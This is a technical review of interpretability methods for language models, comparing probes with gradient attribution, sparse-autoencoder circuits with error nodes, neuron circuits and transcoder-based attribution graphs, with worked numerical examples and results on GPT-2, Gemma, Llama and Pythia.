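A simple probe, here a linear regression that predicts the output from a feature's score, could misestimate the feature's effect on the output. Its slope may include the effects of other features that tend to fire at the same time. The slope also measures differences between prompts, which may not match the model's sensitivity around any one prompt if the output function is curved.

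Researchers can still find the effects because they have access to the model itself. They can change the activation and run the model, or compute the gradient. In the example, the gradient with respect to feature 1 is t.

### Probes and attribution on four models

Guo and colleagues compared probes with gradient attribution on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model. For GPT-2 small, they used Bloom's SAE at the input to layer 6. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including IOI, factual recall and arithmetic.

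They removed one feature at a time, at every position except the first, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Attribution predicted this change from the gradient on the same prompt. The probe predicted it from the activation's score along the feature's direction at the final position. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the log-probability within each task.

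| Model | Correct sign, attribution | Correct sign, probe | Average error, attribution | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes did worse than a coin flip because many features were inactive at the final position. In those cases the probe predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. The comparison therefore exaggerates how misleading probes are in general. When Guo and colleagues averaged over positions instead, this problem almost disappeared. But on GPT-2 small, the new probes still gave a different sign from attribution for 34–40% of features, depending on what was averaged.

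Attribution has limits too, as one of Guo and colleagues' examples shows. Suppose a feature's strength x is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and the output is x²/4. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. The gradient at x = 2 is 1, so attribution predicts a drop of 2 there and an average drop of 1. The probe's slope is 0.5, which gives the correct average. Guo and colleagues' experiments also found that attribution became unreliable for very large changes. When they added a feature's direction at five times its maximum activation, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features.

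All of these interventions keep the reconstruction error. If Guo and colleagues had run the model on the reconstruction without feature i, the total change would have been −fᵢdᵢ − ε, which mixes the feature's effect with the effect of dropping the error. In the earlier two-dimensional example with weights (1, 2), removing the first feature lowers the output from 5 to 2 if the error stays and to 0 if it doesn't. Keeping the error also makes it fair to compare the observations with the interventions, because both concern the same unmodified model.

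### Choosing a circuit's nodes

A node in a circuit is supposed to be something the model uses, so the way a feature fires is not enough to justify including it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns of a similar mistake, since a feature can sharply separate reasoning from other text while responding only to a shallow cue.

Some methods nevertheless use firing patterns to find circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) selects components based on which features are present in SAEs trained on attention-head outputs. Guo and colleagues still consider observational scores useful for finding candidates to test.

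The effect of ablating features can depend heavily on the score used to select them. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by several rules and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 small, the average effect was 0.467 standard deviations for attribution and 0.013 for probe slopes. The rule most like the audit's, which compares average activations on high-scoring and low-scoring prompts, had smaller average effects than attribution in 24 of the 28. Attribution has an advantage in this test because it selects directly for large ablation effects. Guo and colleagues also designed the test after seeing their main results.

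*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers asked the model to answer factual questions deceptively, then made two rankings of its features, one by alignment with a truthfulness probe and one by the output's gradient. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on the probe's list. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were closer, at 12% and 9%.

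Attribution can still miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is f₁ + f₂, capped at 1, and both features equal 2. The gradient with respect to each feature is zero, and removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Researchers therefore need to test groups of features as well as individual ones.

For the audit, one backward pass on each of the 45 "keys" prompts would estimate the effect of each layer-8 feature, and of the reconstruction error, on the right name's log-probability. If the error's estimated effect were large, a circuit made only of SAE features would leave out part of the explanation, no matter which features the researcher chose.

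## Circuits that keep the reconstruction error as a node

To follow a behaviour through a whole model, a researcher needs SAEs at many layers, and their errors build up. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues dealt with this by making each reconstruction error a node in the circuit, alongside the features. They tested the method on Pythia-70M, an open language model with six layers, and Gemma 2 2B, which has 26. The method isn't specific to these models, so a researcher could also use it with the SAEs for GPT-2 small, though the results might differ.

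### Why the errors compound

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M. One covers the token embeddings, and each layer has one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The table shows the effect of replacing activations with their reconstructions, one SAE at a time.

| SAEs | Loss increase from each (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.17 | 98% |
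| Attention outputs | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
| MLP outputs | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
| Residual stream | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

Although most of these SAEs score well on loss recovered, the 19 increases in loss add up to about 3.9 nats, enough to divide the typical probability of the correct token by almost 50. Splicing in all the SAEs together won't raise the loss by exactly this sum. It could well raise it more, since Anders and Bloom found that GPT-2 small's later SAEs usually had larger errors on activations that an earlier SAE had changed. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which adapts the method to a larger model, reports that the accumulated errors "all but destroy model performance". For Gemma 2 2B, Marks and colleagues used public SAEs at 78 points, three per layer.

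Error nodes avoid this problem because adding ε back to x̂ at each point leaves the model's output unchanged. A researcher can then change any feature or error and leave the rest alone.

### Finding the nodes and edges

The method starts from pairs of prompts and a number m that measures the behaviour. For the clean prompt "The teacher" and the patch prompt "The teachers", m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). Every feature and every error vector at each token position is a candidate node.

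A node's indirect effect is the change in m when its value on the clean prompt, a_clean, becomes its value on the patch prompt, a_patch:

IE = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

Marks and colleagues estimate this effect from gradients. Let g(a) be the gradient of m with respect to the node when its value is a. Attribution patching, the first-order estimate described earlier, uses the gradient at the clean value:

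IE ≈ g(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) × [g(a₀) + g(a₁) + … + g(a_{N−1})] · (a_patch − a_clean)

where a_j = a_patch + (j/N)(a_clean − a_patch). They set N to 10.

In the earlier example with an output of x²/4, removing a feature of strength 2 lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 2. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The average is 0.45, which multiplied by the strength of 2 gives a predicted drop of 0.9.

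Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error nodes, but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits. It takes more compute, partly because two nodes can't share a run if one affects the other.

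Marks and colleagues treat the error ε as a constant when they compute a feature's gradient. If the code instead calculated ε as x − x̂, strengthening a feature would change x̂ and ε by opposite amounts, so their sum would stay equal to x and every feature would appear to have no effect. To compute the gradients of earlier nodes, they let the gradient pass through the SAE as if it weren't there.

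Marks and colleagues then average each node's effect over the prompts and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If the prompts follow a template, the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, they add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging.

They estimate edges in a similar way. The weight of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d is approximately

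(gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

with every node between u and d held fixed, so that only the direct connection counts. If u rises by 2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.3 to m, the edge has a weight of 0.3. A separate threshold removes weak edges.

When there is no natural patch prompt, the method uses zero as the patch value. Marks and colleagues used this version to produce circuits for thousands of behaviours they had found by automatically clustering text.

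### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues replace every node outside it with its average value at that position and measure m again. Faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the average result for the full model and m(∅) is the result when every node has its average value. If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 0.75. Ideally it is 1. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that work against the behaviour.

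To measure completeness, they remove the circuit from the model and calculate the faithfulness of what remains. The ideal score is 0, because if the circuit contains everything relevant, the rest of the model can't do the task.

Both tests remove nodes but not individual edges, so a circuit can score well even if its edges are wrong. Marks and colleagues also leave the first third of the model out of the evaluation, because early nodes tend to respond to specific words and the test prompts contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit.

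Faithfulness also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, a circuit scores 2 and 1, and the empty circuit scores 0 on both. Faithfulness is 0.4 on the first prompt and 5 on the second, for an average of 2.7. Dividing the average scores instead, as in the definition above, gives 1.5/2.6, or about 0.58.

Researchers who later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B ran into this problem. They averaged faithfulness over individual prompts, and a circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83. When they kept only the prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, about a third of the total, the score fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the others, a split that dividing the averages would not have revealed either.

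### Subject-verb agreement

The main test was whether the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. It used four kinds of prompt:

| Structure | Prompt | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "are" over "is" |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "like" over "likes" |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does" over "do" |
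| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have" over "has" |

When circuits could include error nodes, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits made of what *Sparse Feature Circuits* calls neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively, to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors the circuits with error nodes, because each error node counts as one node but is a whole vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M's residual stream and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B's.

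Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage. Also removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted both models, and adding more features to the circuit could not restore full performance.

The difference makes sense because attention and MLP outputs are only part of what later layers receive, whereas a residual-stream SAE reconstructs everything they receive from that position. If the SAE misses something and the error node is removed, later layers can't get that information from that position.

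Removing just a few features also eliminated the model's performance, even with every error left in place. The model therefore needs both the features and the errors to do the task. This resembles Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs both of its inputs.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to label by hand. This left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote matching verbs. Features that detect the boundaries of the clause help move this information to its end, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma 2 2B also has features that stay active throughout a singular or plural noun phrase.

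More than 85% of the features in these circuits also appeared in the circuits for prepositional phrases, which suggests the models process the two structures similarly. But each of the labelled circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and the higher scores came from larger circuits that nobody had labelled in full.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%. They examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed those. Its answers then matched gender 54% of the time, close to chance, and profession 89%.

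When they then retrained the classifier on the original biased data, its match with gender stayed low, at 52%. The reconstruction errors were still in place, so they apparently contained little information about gender that the classifier could easily use. Errors that are essential for one task may therefore matter little for another.

### Do error nodes reward worse SAEs?

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* argues that error nodes create a bad incentive. Without them, a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit for the same number of nodes. When they are included, the circuit can become smaller and more faithful as the SAE gets worse, because a worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error, and a single node carries all of that error.

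In the extreme case, an SAE outputs the same vector for every input, so all the information is in the errors. A circuit made only of error nodes, one per token position at each point where an SAE is applied, would then be perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

One reply is that the method at least measures how much of the effect passes through the errors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports faithfulness with and without error nodes, and its diagrams draw errors as triangles, shaded by the size of their effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues noted that errors generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. They judged the SAEs' quality informally and gave no figures.

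The reply works against the extreme case, where the errors' share would be 100%. It doesn't make faithfulness a good score for comparing SAEs, and researchers still have to report the share. A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better circuit either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on copying, subject-verb agreement and IOI. Unexplained variance barely correlated with how often predicted effects had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.01). The correlation was stronger (0.27 to 0.43) for a measure of how poorly single-feature effects account for the effect of several features together. This matters whenever researchers select a circuit's nodes one at a time.

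### Using fewer SAEs instead

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* avoids error nodes by using only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. Errors compound much less across four SAEs than across 78. The method also replaces thresholds with a learned mask that turns each feature on or off. Training adjusts the mask for all features together so that the circuit's logit difference matches the model's with as few features as possible.

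A feature may have a large effect only through a later feature. If the later feature falls just below the threshold, the earlier one stays in the circuit but can't affect the output. Choosing the features together avoids this problem. On all the tasks tested, learned masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients for the same number of features, though the difference was small for subject-verb agreement. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

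A mask trained to reproduce an output could find features that are sufficient for the task but the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers removed random groups of 14 features from a 55-feature agreement circuit and from the full model. Performance fell by similar amounts in both, so the model seems to use these features.

They also used a circuit to predict a mistake by the model. The task was to look up a name in a Python dictionary, which produces an error message if the name is not one of the keys. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated token was a key. So the researchers wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value but not a key, and prompted the model to look up "Ethan". The model should have predicted "Traceback", the start of the error message, but it gave that token a probability of only 8% and gave 66% to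 "1", the start of a number. This test used the full model, so reconstruction error can't explain the result.

The disadvantage is that the circuit doesn't show what happens in the layers between SAEs. A commenter pointed out that a single SAE at the last layer could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly without explaining how the model computed it. IOI was also difficult for this method. For "Mary" to reach the output, every SAE on the way needs a feature for "Mary", even if the layers between do nothing with it. The same is true for every other name, so the circuit becomes large.

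### What the error nodes do

The researchers who repeated the agreement experiment on Gemma 2 2B also tried to find out why the residual-stream errors matter so much. They used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb should agree with "girls". When they replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, faithfulness fell to 0.13. At that token, they then set the SAE features with the largest estimated effects back to their normal values.

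| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top feature in layer 18 | Almost unchanged |
| 25 features in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| 3 features in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The errors seem to matter mainly because later features depend on them. In support of this, removing errors from a few neighbouring layers at a time did the most damage in layers 14 to 17, just before the important features appear, while removing them only from layer 18 onwards had very little effect. The last layer was an exception in the restoration experiments, since no set of restored features could make up for removing its error.

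The researchers' preferred explanation was that the model builds some features gradually over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might not capture a partly built feature, which would then end up in the error. The SAEs might also have missed some ordinary features, or the model might represent the same information in more than one way.

The restoration experiment shows where the errors' effects go but not what the errors represent, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. By layer 21, a few features may already represent whether the verb should be singular or plural. Restoring them would then give the model the information it needs, whatever the missing errors contained.

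The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the errors of a single SAE. The classifiers could recover simple facts about a sentence, such as whether it contained the word "not". At first, the errors seemed to work better than the full residual stream, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method. The result fits Engels and colleagues' finding that much of the error is predictable from the activation, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information.

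### Prompts that the average circuit misses

A circuit can also leave out something important that the SAE did represent. For example, across 5,000 prompts asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word starting with "E", two features in layer 5 had average effects about ten times as large as any other feature's. A circuit chosen by average effect would probably keep these two and drop the rest.

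On about 20% of the prompts, however, a feature other than the two main ones had the largest effect. Its direction was usually almost perpendicular to theirs. Its cosine similarity with either of them exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter for features in general.

Feature absorption could explain part of this, since a feature for a particular word can activate in place of a general first-letter feature. But an absorbing feature should contain some of the general feature's direction, so the low similarity suggests that something else also contributes. The researchers identified these cases from estimated effects without running the two-feature circuit on them, so the circuit may still give the right answer on some. If the missing feature were in the SAE but outside the circuit, an error node at this layer would not help, because the error contains only what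 the whole SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Circuits made of neurons

The model's own neurons have no reconstruction error, so using SAE features instead is justified only if they give better circuits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* seemed to show a large advantage for features over "neurons", by which it meant coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. There is no particular reason for these coordinates to be meaningful individually, and the same is true of the residual stream's coordinates in GPT-2 small.

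*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the activations inside each MLP, before its final matrix mixes them. The MLP applies its nonlinearity to each of these values separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in the activation space. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits still needed somewhat more nodes than SAE circuits.

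A different attribution method closed the remaining gap. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt. For example, it freezes the attention weights and the scale in each normalisation step. A neuron's score is then

(v_clean − v_patch) × (gradient of m in the linearised model)

where v is the neuron's activation. The score is positive if the neuron helps to produce the clean prompt's answer.

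Llama's MLPs need one more correction because they multiply two functions of their input. For example, if f(x) = x², the input times the gradient is x × 2x, which is twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication so the contributions add up to the right total. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They matched the SAE circuits even though Arora and colleagues gave those circuits the advantage of including error nodes. Results with integrated gradients on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, and wider SAEs made little difference.

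The neuron circuits are not necessarily easier to understand. One important neuron in Llama fires positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is also a problem, because they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness when starting from the top 1,000 neurons.

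They nevertheless found meaningful groups of neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly clear descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

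These results may not carry over to GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues suggest that Llama's multiplicative MLPs may make its neurons sparser, and GPT-2's MLPs are not multiplicative. IOI also depends heavily on attention heads, whose outputs are not MLP neurons. A fair test would compare SAE features with GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons on a task that depends mostly on its MLPs.

### What to ask of a published feature circuit

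The most informative number is often the faithfulness without error nodes. It should come with the errors' share of the total effect, calculated from absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. If two features contribute 3 and −1 to the output and two error nodes contribute 2 and −2, the errors' net contribution is zero, but they account for 4 of the 8 units of absolute effect. The errors' layers also matter, because errors just before the main features probably contain part of what produces those features.

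A faithfulness score should be for the circuit shown in the diagram. If a paper reports a high score for 500 nodes but explains a 50-node version, readers need the score for the 50-node version. They may also want to check which parts of the model the researchers left intact during the test, and whether they removed edges as well as nodes.

An average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails completely, so a good report shows the spread over individual prompts. If the circuit fails on some prompts, the features with the largest effects on them may reveal a second mechanism. Running the same attribution method on MLP neurons shows whether the SAE was needed to get a small circuit.

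Kissane and colleagues could not trace the whole IOI circuit in GPT-2 small because their SAEs lost too much information in attention layers 7 to 11. Error nodes would make a complete circuit possible, and the main question would be what they contribute in those layers. If the signals from the S-inhibition heads or the names copied by the name movers were mostly in the errors, the circuit's central steps would still be unexplained.

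## Replacing MLP layers with sparse approximations

When Kissane and colleagues traced attention features back through GPT-2 small, they had to stop at every MLP. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation that a researcher can trace through. The approximation's error can hide part of the computation, as an SAE's error can.

### Why an MLP blocks the trace

Each neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of the MLP's inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. An SAE feature typically affects many of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer, and its effect on each one depends on what else is in the input.

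A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose its output is ReLU(z + s − 2), where z is the strength of a feature and s is the contribution of everything else. The feature has a strength of 1 on three prompts:

| s | Output | Output without the feature | Feature's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function than ReLU, but the same problem arises.)

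Gradients have the same limitation. Let z′ be a feature after the MLP and y the MLP's activations. The attribution from z to z′ is

z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

and the last factor changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one prompt. The attribution on that prompt can't tell a researcher whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but no longer describes any particular prompt.

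### How a transcoder works

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. If x is the input, the transcoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

A transcoder is easier to trace than the MLP layer it replaces, even though it is itself a wide MLP with a nonlinearity. Ge and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. The transcoder's neurons are the features, few of them are active at once, and people can interpret many of them. The nonlinearity is therefore inside each node of the circuit, and the connections between nodes are linear.

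Let dᵢ be the direction that feature i writes to the residual stream, and eⱼ the direction that feature j in a later transcoder reads from it. Because the residual stream is a sum, feature i's direct contribution to feature j at the same position is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Feature i in an earlier transcoder contributes its activation times dᵢ · eⱼ to feature j's input before the ReLU, leaving out the scale in LayerNorm. Here dᵢ is feature i's decoder vector and eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.4, feature i contributes 2 on a prompt where its activation is 5, and 0.8 on a prompt where its activation is 2. When information comes from an earlier position, the calculation also includes the attention head's weights and its attention pattern, which the method holds fixed.

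A researcher can also use a token's embedding in place of dᵢ to find which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which are common endings of Eastern European surnames.

The fixed weights describe connections that could matter, but many of them may never do so. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found large weights between features that never fire together on real text. Many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game seemed unrelated to games. Weighting each connection by how often its two features fire together made the list more sensible, but the ranking then depended heavily on those frequencies.

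Dunefsky and colleagues tested how informative the connections between features are by trying to identify randomly chosen layer-8 features without seeing the text that activated them. One feature received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They correctly guessed that it fired on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They misidentified at least one other feature.

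A third feature shows what the approximation can lose. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. Much of the distinction between the two uses of "caught" was therefore in the transcoders' errors.

### Sparsity and fidelity compared with SAEs

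An SAE on an MLP's output is given the vector it has to reconstruct, whereas a transcoder has to predict that vector from the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 60 million training tokens and dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream. At a given L0, splicing in a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than splicing in an SAE did, even though the transcoder's task might be expected to be harder. The transcoders seemed to have a greater advantage in the larger models.

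The comparison may favour transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on them and then used the same rate for the SAEs. They also compared only the average loss, not what the two kinds of error contain.

They also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. For this test, the SAE was trained on the MLP's input, so both sets of features read from the same activations. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Among these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to fire on a particular token regardless of context.

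### The "greater-than" circuit

GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that the layer-10 MLP is important for this and that some of its neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same behaviour with transcoders, using every starting year from 1700 to 1799. They selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most between prompts, then traced them back through attention head 9.1 to features in the first MLP that fire on two-digit numbers. This was encouraging because only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The three layer-10 features that varied most each responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years after that range.

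To see how many features the task needs, they kept the k features that varied most, set the rest to zero, and measured

P(years after the starting year) − P(years up to and including it)

They did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features performed better than an equal number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance.

Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this is because the feature promotes all years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score uses a softmax over only the year tokens, which cancels any equal increase. The increase wasn't exactly equal, and the feature may also have affected the output through layer 11.

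The test replaced the MLP with the transcoder without adding the error back. Even the complete transcoder did worse than the original MLP, so its error contained something useful for the task. Features that fire on ranges of years therefore approximate layer 10 well but leave part of its computation unexplained.

### A linear graph of GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues extended this approach to the whole model. They trained SAEs on the word embeddings and on every attention output. For every MLP, they trained a transcoder, which they also call a "skip SAE". The residual stream at any point is then a sum of features, errors and the position embedding. If the attention patterns are fixed, every connection between nodes is linear.

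Ge and colleagues find a circuit by working backwards from an output and scoring each node by attribution. The usual method calculates all the scores and then removes the nodes below a threshold. They instead remove nodes during the backward pass, so that a removed node can't add to the scores of earlier nodes.

Suppose features A and C contribute 5 and −4 to feature B, which passes its total of 1 to the output. With a threshold of 2, the usual method removes B but keeps A, even though A affects the output only through B. Ge and colleagues' method removes B first, which reduces A's score to zero, so it removes A too. On 20 IOI prompts, their circuits recovered more of the output than circuits from the usual method with the same number of nodes.

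The same example shows a weakness of the algorithm, which must use a positive threshold and removes every node that scores below it, including all nodes with negative scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps A and B but drops C, whose score is −4. The circuit then appears to contribute 5 to the output, when the actual total was 1. Ge and colleagues also remove all the error nodes at the start, so the circuit contains only interpretable inputs but may be missing part of the computation.

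One circuit tracks square brackets. A feature in the layer-1 attention output fires on text inside brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. In the input "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature from the first MLP contributed 103% of this feature's activation at "2" and 314% at "3", after the inner bracket had closed. The positive contribution can be much larger than the total because closing-bracket features suppress the same feature, mostly through the same attention head. A circuit without negative contributions would not show how the model tracks nesting depth.

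They also traced how the model predicts the "M" of "WebM" the second time the word appears. At the second "Web", an induction feature gets most of its activation from features at the first "M", with one contributing 35% and the next seven another 33%. The induction head attends to this "M" because a feature for "Web" in its query matches a feature for "the previous token was Web" in its key. Most of the signal passes through head 5.1. Kissane and colleagues had found that this head needs at least two matching tokens, and here "in Web" repeats.

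On an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt in which Mary is named first, the "Mary" token activates a feature for a person or thing likely to be the main topic, and the name mover heads use this feature to locate that token.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often appears as a chain of similar features, one per layer. Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders to shorten these chains. A feature still reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths at that layer are

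a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the reconstruction of the layer's MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where E_ℓ is the encoder and each D is a separate decoder matrix. Training minimises the squared error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model computes the answer in several steps, the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues note that Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other in the separate transcoders, an interaction the cross-layer version could not show.

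Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction produces a complete replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. Its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, they instead build a local replacement model:

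1. They run the original model and freeze its attention patterns and LayerNorm scales.
2. At every layer and position, they subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output to get the error.
3. They add each error back as a constant.

The local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, however inaccurate the transcoder is.

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, token embeddings, errors and possible output tokens. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is s's activation times the summed weights of all linear paths from s to t, including those through attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the nonlinearity. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops at them.

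Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They typically remove about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand. For the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter.

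Researchers use such graphs to form explanations, then test them by changing features in the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses graphs from ordinary transcoders to study Qwen-3, a family of open models. The 14-billion-parameter version follows "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph suggested that features for "accountant" were already active and influenced the choice of article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts where it was the right article.

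### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another through all possible paths is an entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

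The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens, with the rest starting from error nodes. The **completeness score** is the share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output most.

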